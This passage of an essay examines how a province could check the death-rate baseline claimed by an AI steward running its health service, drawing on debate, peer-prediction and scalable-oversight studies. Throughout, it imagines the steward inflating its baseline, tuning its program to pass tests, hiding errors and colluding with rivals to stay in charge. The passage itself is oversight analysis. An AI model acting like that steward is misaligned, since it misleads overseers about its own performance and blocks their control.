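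The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is large, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so they ended up only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the change was far from statistically significant. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

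Debate gave AI judges no comparable gain in most of the settings tested. GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed a decline that was not significant. In panels of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the reverse was true in mixed panels. A province would therefore have less evidence to support automated judging than human judging.

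Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for when debate does help AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of models tested, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with the proposer alone, on a measure that equally weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

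In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The successful judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, and accepting an inflated baseline is the similar mistake that the province most needs to avoid.

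Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. The province could start with a single written criticism of the steward's baseline, which would use far fewer resources than a long debate. It could also test the rival and the judge beforehand on old evaluations with planted errors, to see whether the rival finds the errors and the judge checks the rival's claims.

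In earlier studies, debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and less when the judge could see everything. The province's judge would be in between, with permission to read all the frozen records but no time to do so.

Judges can also respond to the wrong features of an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested this by having AI debaters present the same facts and conclusions in different styles of reasoning, and concluded that cognitive biases do compromise debate. Training the debaters may help or make things worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in the judge's scoring. But Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge even as their accuracy in mathematics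 rose.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and in most of them the debaters and judges differed only modestly in ability. No one has tested debate on a counterfactual like the province's, where the judge's answer can't be marked right or wrong.

### Errors that both systems share

A contest can't expose a mistake that both systems make. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed figure is 94%, the overlap beyond chance is

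$$\frac{0.94 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.67,$$

where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. After allowing for accuracy, they also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge from a different company than the steward's therefore wouldn't necessarily avoid the self-preference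 problem.

The study tested models available by early 2025 and didn't establish why their mistakes converge. It also used multiple-choice questions, which differ from estimating a death rate, and developers might be able to build a rival that makes different mistakes. But if the trend holds for baseline estimates, the systems capable enough to challenge a steward would also be the most likely to repeat its mistakes.

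When errors overlap, adding more systems helps very little. If $n$ unbiased estimates each have a standard deviation of $s$, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

When estimates have a correlation of 0.9, averaging two of them reduces the standard deviation by only 2.5%, and averaging more can reduce it by at most about 5%. The table uses a standard deviation of 30 deaths per 100,000 for a single estimate.

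| Estimates averaged | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 26.0 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 23.2 | 28.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the gap between two baselines has a standard deviation of only about 13, so a judge who based the range on that gap would usually make it much too narrow.

The same overlap makes it easier to catch a steward that inflates its baseline when its rival does not. If honest systems typically differ by about 13, a steward that adds 120 will stand out. The contest is therefore better at detecting a bias that only the steward has than at finding the true counterfactual. It would miss a bias towards AI management that the rival shared.

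A less accurate estimator may be more useful than another capable one if its errors differ from the steward's. Suppose the steward's estimate has a standard deviation of 30, and a human team using a simple comparison has a standard deviation of 45 but makes errors unrelated to the steward's. The province could combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the steward's, and get a standard deviation of about 25. Combining AI systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would not bring it below 28, however many were used. The province could estimate the overlap in errors in advance by giving each candidate questions with known answers.

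Running one model several times can correct careless mistakes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found that panels of three runs of the same model checked reasoning better than any of the runs did alone, mostly by catching more errors. But how well a panel could do still depended on the strength of the model, so more runs cannot replace a different estimator.

### Rivals with something to gain

A rival that would replace the steward has a reason to understate the steward's benefit. If the true counterfactual is 480, the rival might submit 420, which would reduce the credited benefit from 80 to 20. If the judge averaged 420 and the steward's 600 to get 510, both systems would learn to submit more extreme numbers. The judge in step 5 therefore reports a range and reasons instead of a midpoint.

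The rival could also have an incentive to support an inflated baseline. If the province might hand the service back to people, a rival that wants the job needs human care to look bad. It might accept the baseline of 600 and argue only that it would do better than the steward. Both systems would then gain from the same inflated number, so their interests would not be opposed in the way Milgrom and Roberts's result requires.

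The United States tried a contest between rival human analysts in 1976. A board of outside advisers to the president thought that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and proposed having outside experts analyse the same secret data. The Los Angeles Times (1993) recounted that the proposal's supporters hoped for more pessimistic estimates, and that the CIA's director, William Colby, rejected the idea in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, the outsiders formed three panels, on missile accuracy, air defences and Soviet intentions. The last became known as Team B.

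Team B concluded that the CIA had consistently underestimated the Soviet threat. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* points out that Team B dismissed signs that Soviet military production was starting to stagnate. Team B also argued that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes later testimony that they did not believe this, and that a 1968 Soviet study had concluded that the country couldn't win even by striking first. The former officials may have wanted to seem peaceful, but their testimony contradicts Team B on a central point.

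The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* called outside review legitimate and found some of the outsiders' criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But the committee said that the panel on Soviet intentions represented only one segment of opinion, which made its contribution less valuable. It didn't try to judge whose estimates were correct. Arms Control Wonk (2012) argues that the CIA tended to underestimate the growth of Soviet programmes in the 1970s and overestimated the threat in the 1980s, and that Team B was the turning point.

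One historical case can't show how often rivals err in the direction of their brief, but it does show that access to the same data doesn't prevent this, because whoever selects the rival can largely determine what the rival will say. Team B also did better on missiles, which people could measure, than on intentions, and a counterfactual is more like an intention because it can't be measured. The contest also didn't expose the mistakes that both sides made. William Burr, who analysed the interviews for the National Security Archive, concluded that the CIA's analysts had also misunderstood Soviet thinking about nuclear war.

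The province could bar the rival and its owner from ever running the health service, and pay the rival for predictions that the new data confirm. It could also let the steward's critics and its supporters each nominate a rival. Rivals might still cooperate with the steward instead of contesting its baseline. *Trust but Verify* (2026) acknowledges that two colluding models could defeat its method of having one model check another.

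### An estimator without goals

Developers could try to build a system with no stake in the answer, instead of setting one interested system against another. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe such a project at LawZero, an organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper. They want a system that understands the world very well but has little power to act and no preference about what happens.

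The design's two main parts are a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an *estimator*, which gives the probability that each is true. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a self-serving argument from the generator. The estimator's training data would record who made each claim. A report from the steward would appear as "the steward wrote that 600 would have died" rather than as a fact, and the estimator would have to infer from other evidence how far to believe it.

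Fornasiere and colleagues also want the estimator's training to include no information about the effects of its predictions, a property they call *consequence invariance*. An estimator trained this way would get no feedback from contract renewals, so it couldn't learn which baselines keep anyone in charge. It would also address a concern about rivals, because it would search without needing a stake.

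The project is unfinished, and Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing each component at increasing scale. One unsolved problem is that people may act on a prediction and so change the outcome. An estimator that ignores this will make mistakes, but one that takes it into account might choose self-fulfilling predictions. Drawing on the earlier work on counterfactual oracles, they propose asking the estimator only what would happen if it gave a particular answer. They write that getting accurate replies to such questions "remains an open problem".

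The province would also need a way to confirm that the finished system had no goals. Fornasiere and colleagues expect, but have not yet shown, that requiring it to state its causal reasoning openly would make hidden preferences easier to find. Whoever operates the estimator would still choose its questions and data. An official who wanted to keep the steward could ask how many people would have died with no organised health service, and get an honest but irrelevant answer.

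An estimator with no goals could still be wrong. It could share the steward's mistakes about heart disease if both were trained on the same medical literature. If the steward had left one death in ten out of the register, the estimator might detect signs that the register was incomplete, but somebody would still have to check the cemeteries to confirm it.

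## Can weaker estimators keep up with a more capable steward?

A contest over the baseline works best when the province has a rival about as capable as the steward, but the province may not have one. The *capability gap* is how much better the steward is than its checkers at modelling, arguing and finding errors. A weaker checker might still build a baseline as good as the steward's, or find the flaw in it. If it can do neither, it might at least limit the harm from an inflated baseline.

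### How far behind public models are

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* AI model, so a province could build its own baseline with one. The best of these models are a few months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the companies that own them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026, or 8 points on its index of general ability, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

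The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. That summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models.

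The lag could also grow. Chinese developers make several of the best open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of a nine-month lag if those developers lose access to advanced chips and to *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Several Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. An open-weight model distilled from the steward would be more likely to share its mistakes.

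### What a lag in months leaves out

These figures compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a steward might run on one of those. None of the figures measures the lag in estimating counterfactuals. The lag in cybersecurity differs from the lag in general ability, so the province can't assume that either applies to counterfactual estimates. A four-month lag also matters more when AI is improving quickly.

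Access to records may matter more than the lag. Suppose an estimate of the counterfactual has three sources of error. Imperfect modelling adds an error with a standard deviation of 15 deaths per 100,000 for the steward and 20 for an outsider using an open-weight model. Working from published totals instead of full records adds 40. Uncertainty about what the old service would have done adds 30 for everyone. If these errors are unrelated, the squares of their standard deviations add up.

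| Estimator | Standard deviation of the total error |
|---|---|
| Steward, full records | 34 |
| Outsider, full records | 36 |
| Outsider, published totals only | 54 |
| Outsider with the steward's modelling skill, published totals only | 52 |

The outsider's error would fall from 54 to 52 if it had the steward's skill, or to 36 if it had the records instead. With the same records, the outsider does almost as well as the steward, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about decisions the old service never had to make.

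The steward could have an advantage that newer models wouldn't remove. After fifteen years of running the clinics, it might have information that isn't in any file, such as which districts used to report deaths late. It might also be able to build a kind of simulation that its checkers couldn't.

The province can still work around the lag by waiting. If open-weight models are seven months behind, the best one available in August will be about as capable as the closed model that produced a baseline in January. The province could store the records and the steward's program in January, have an independent estimator redo the baseline a year later, and hold back part of the steward's fee until then. The estimator might then have a better model than the one the steward used. Waiting wouldn't help with urgent decisions, or if the steward's private model were years ahead.

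A weaker estimator can therefore produce an equally good baseline if it has the same records, the province can wait, and the steward has no important knowledge or methods that the estimator lacks.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Finding a flaw can be easier than producing a better estimate. Researchers have tested whether weaker judges can find flaws by having them assess stronger AI systems on questions with known answers.

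Two studies were encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their main result in their title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that weak AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and found some evidence that they did better with stronger debaters. However, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was easy to improve on, and debate had no clear advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, many human judges went wrong because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

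Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the capability gap more systematically. They had many pairs of language models play four games in which one model tries to catch or resist another. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has a chance of winning of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{400/400}} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

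They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They could then plot each model's game performance against that rating.

In the debate game, a judge read a three-round debate without seeing the source material. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests that a judge can cope with very persuasive systems, as long as they argue against each other. In each debate, the same model argued both sides, so the two sides were equally able. A steward facing a much weaker rival would have an advantage that this experiment didn't test.

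Engels and colleagues also estimated the outcome for a gap of 400 points in general ability. They assumed that the weak overseer could check a slightly stronger model, which would then check a stronger one, in a chain with the best possible number of links.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
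| Backdoor code | Find a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system escaping from its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win. All four figures assume that the trends in the experiments continue and that success at one link doesn't affect success at the next. Engels and colleagues also told the models to be deceptive, and this deception may differ from the kind that arises in training.

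The backdoor game most resembles the task of finding an error planted in a steward's program. More capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, the stronger models' changes were no harder to detect. The low figure of 10% is therefore weak evidence that a more capable steward would be better at hiding its errors.

People may also be easier to mislead when they know little about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how often language models changed people's minds when arguing for true and false claims. When people were unsure of their original answer, true and false claims were equally persuasive. False claims were relatively less successful against people who were confident in the truth. Arguing for the truth also gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than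 it gave human ones, perhaps because the AI systems were more persuasive in general. A minister with no idea whether 480 or 600 is more plausible would be least able to resist a false baseline.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

*Peer prediction* scores each answer by how much it helps to predict what others will answer, so no judge has to decide which answer is right. Economists developed it for surveys and similar tasks in which nobody can check the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

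Suppose the province asks several AI systems whether the old service would have bought the new heart drug. A small model, called the *expert*, first estimates the probability of another system's answer before reading any answers. It then reads the steward's answer and updates its estimate. The steward's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the steward's answer raises the probability of the other system's actual answer from 50% to 80%, the steward scores $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the steward scores $\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.92$. The province repeats this for every pair of systems and adds up the scores.

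The reasoning is that an honest answer contains information about the world, and so about other honest systems' answers. If all the systems start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no system can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. It also gives each system at least as high an expected score as any other equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues proved that this remains approximately true when starting beliefs differ, provided the pool of systems and experts is large and diverse.

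They also found that the method resisted deception better as the capability gap grew. AI models acting as ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100 times. In one test, an expert with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared each answering model's honest and deceptive answers. The honest answer got the higher score on 54% of questions when the answering model was the same size as the expert, and on 80% when it had 3 billion parameters. The improvement wasn't steady, and the figures for two models with 7 billion parameters were lower, at 72% and 79%.

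Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from an informant, but one who can't has to rely on the informant. An honest account then helps a lot and a false one does more damage, so their scores differ more.

The method can fail when many systems are deceptive. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, it penalised deception by one participant but rewarded deception by two or three. A much smaller expert gave better results, though they were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The deceptive models in these tests had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

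This weakness would matter if neighbouring provinces had stewards of their own. If three stewards overstated their baselines for the same reason, their answers would predict one another well, and an honest system that disagreed might get the lowest score. An honest mistake that every system made could also score highly. A steward might also accept a low score if a high baseline kept it in charge.

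A weaker checker can find an error in the steward's estimate if it can verify the part that is wrong and a capable critic directs it there. Peer prediction may also let it detect dishonesty if enough of the other systems are honest.

### Questions without an answer key

As in the other experiments on debate, the researchers knew the right answers, but nobody knows the province's counterfactual. Peer prediction can calculate scores without the answers, but Qiu and colleagues needed them to check whether the scores were any good.

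Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Estimating what a health minister would have bought is more like answering a history question than a mathematics question.

Some counterfactuals have known answers, however. The province can use them to test the steward's program even if it can't write a better one.

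### Outcomes the steward couldn't have affected

If the steward had no effect on an outcome, the correct baseline is the observed figure, because the outcome would have been the same without the steward. Evaluators call the comparison of an estimated baseline with this figure a *placebo test*.

For example, some people die at the scene of a road accident before anyone can call an ambulance. If the steward has no control over roads or driving, it can't have changed the number of these deaths. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die this way each year, but the steward's program estimates that 12.5 would have died without the steward. The program has credited the steward with preventing deaths it couldn't have prevented. In a province of 5 million people, the program would estimate 625 deaths when there were 500. Such a count typically varies by only about 22 by chance, so chance is unlikely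 to explain the difference.

This test requires little skill beyond choosing a suitable outcome and running the program. But it can't show what the baseline for all deaths should be. The program's estimate for road deaths is 25% too high, but any error in the steward's baseline of 600 might be unrelated, so reducing that baseline proportionally, to 480, might not correct it. The program could also pass the test and still be wrong about the heart drug, because the drug doesn't affect road deaths. A test is more informative if the outcome depends on the assumptions in dispute.

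The steward could adjust its program to pass any test it knew about. The province should therefore choose the outcomes secretly and reveal them only after the steward has submitted a finished program. The province would also need someone to confirm that the steward had no influence on those outcomes.

### Running the program on the past

The province can also test the program by pretending that the steward arrived earlier than it did. The province gives the program records that end ten years before the real start and has it predict the death rate five years later, when people were still running the service. If the program predicts 700 deaths per 100,000 and the register shows 625, the prediction is 12% too high. Repeating the test for other years and for the eight neighbouring provinces would show whether the program usually overestimates.

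If the program overestimated by about 12% each time, the province would have good reason to distrust the figure of 600. Correcting for that error would give about 536, and a credited benefit of 136 instead of 200. The correction would still be rough, since the program's errors could change when conditions do. A program might predict deaths accurately for twenty years and then fail when a new drug appeared.

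An AI system already exposed to the later records could repeat them and appear to predict them. So the test needs a program that uses only the earlier data, or an AI model trained before the later records existed. It also needs a pass mark that the steward can't lower. Forest-carbon developers tested their risk maps on past clearing, but some maps that scored below 1% still passed.

A steward can still choose selectively among the models that pass the test. In the earlier example, a steward that chose the highest of 100 unbiased models had an expected baseline of 555. If only 30 of them passed, and their past performance was unrelated to their present errors, choosing the highest of those 30 would give an expected baseline of about 541. The test would reduce the exaggeration further if the models with the largest errors now had also done badly in the past.

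### Worst-case bounds

The province could work out every baseline value consistent with what it has observed, instead of choosing one. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which gives a range for the benefit without assuming anything about how people would have fared otherwise.

Suppose each person's health has a score from 0 to 1. The steward looks after 90% of people, whose average score is 0.8, and the other 10% have an average of 0.6. Let $z$ be the average that the first group would have had without the steward. Averaged over the whole population, the benefit of having the steward is

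$$0.9 \times (0.8 - z).$$

Nobody observes $z$, but it must be between 0 and 1. The benefit is −0.18 if $z$ is 1 and 0.72 if $z$ is 0. Without further assumptions, any benefit between those figures is possible.

The calculation doesn't use the score of 0.6. People outside the steward's care provide evidence about everyone else only if the province assumes some connection between the groups, and stronger assumptions give narrower ranges.

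| Assumed average without the steward, for people now in its care | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | −0.18 to 0.72 |
| At least as high as for people outside its care (0.6 or more) | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Within 0.1 of people outside its care (0.5 to 0.7) | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| The same as for people outside its care (0.6) | 0.18 |

Choosing a large holdout by lottery would justify the assumption in the last row, apart from random error. Without a lottery, someone has to defend that assumption, but a minister can understand and question "within 0.1" more easily than a simulation.

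In general, if the steward looks after a share $g$ of the population and their average score is $m$, the benefit lies between

$$-g(1-m) \quad\text{and}\quad gm.$$

The width of this range is $g$, the share of people in the steward's care. With $m$ at 0.8, the range is −0.02 to 0.08 if the steward looks after 10% of people, −0.10 to 0.40 if it looks after half, and −0.20 to 0.80 if it looks after everyone. In the last case, the province has no information about life without the steward, so all it knows about the unobserved score is that it must lie between 0 and 1.

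Even at 10%, the range includes zero, so worst-case bounds alone can't establish that the steward does any good. They are even less informative about whether the steward should look after everyone rather than no one, because that also requires guessing how the people outside its care would fare under it. In the example, the range widens to −0.24 to 0.76.

### Using simple records to limit the damage

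For death rates, the worst case is useless because it allows for everyone dying without the steward. The province can get a more useful range from the death registers of its eight neighbours, where death rates fell by between 10% and 30% while the steward was in charge of the province. If the old service would have achieved a fall within that range, the province's rate would have dropped from 600 to between 540 and 420. The observed rate was 400, so on that assumption the steward's benefit is between 20 and 140.

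This calculation rules out the claim of 200, and anyone with the registers can do it. The range would be wrong if the old service would have performed unusually well or badly, so the province might widen the assumed fall to between 5% and 35%. The benefit would then lie between −10 and 170, which still excludes 200 but no longer shows that the steward saved any lives. Neither range shows whether a reformed human service that averts 100 deaths would be better.

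The province could use the upper end of the range as a cap. Suppose the steward's owner gets a fee for each death averted, and the true benefit is 80 per 100,000. If the province accepted the steward's claim of 200, it would pay for 120 deaths that the steward didn't avert. A cap of 140 would limit the excess to 60. The owner could ask for a higher cap by producing evidence that outsiders can check, such as purchase records showing that the old service was unusually slow to adopt new drugs. The steward would then do the harder work of finding the evidence, and the province would only have to verify it.

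Under a cap, a steward that really averted 200 deaths would get credit for only 140 unless it could find such evidence. That might discourage a company from offering an excellent steward, or lead the province to replace one.

A province much less skilled than its steward can use these checks if it can count the outcomes itself, choose the tests after the steward has committed to a program, and still observe people outside a steward's care. If every neighbour adopted a steward, the range of 20 to 140 would soon be out of date.
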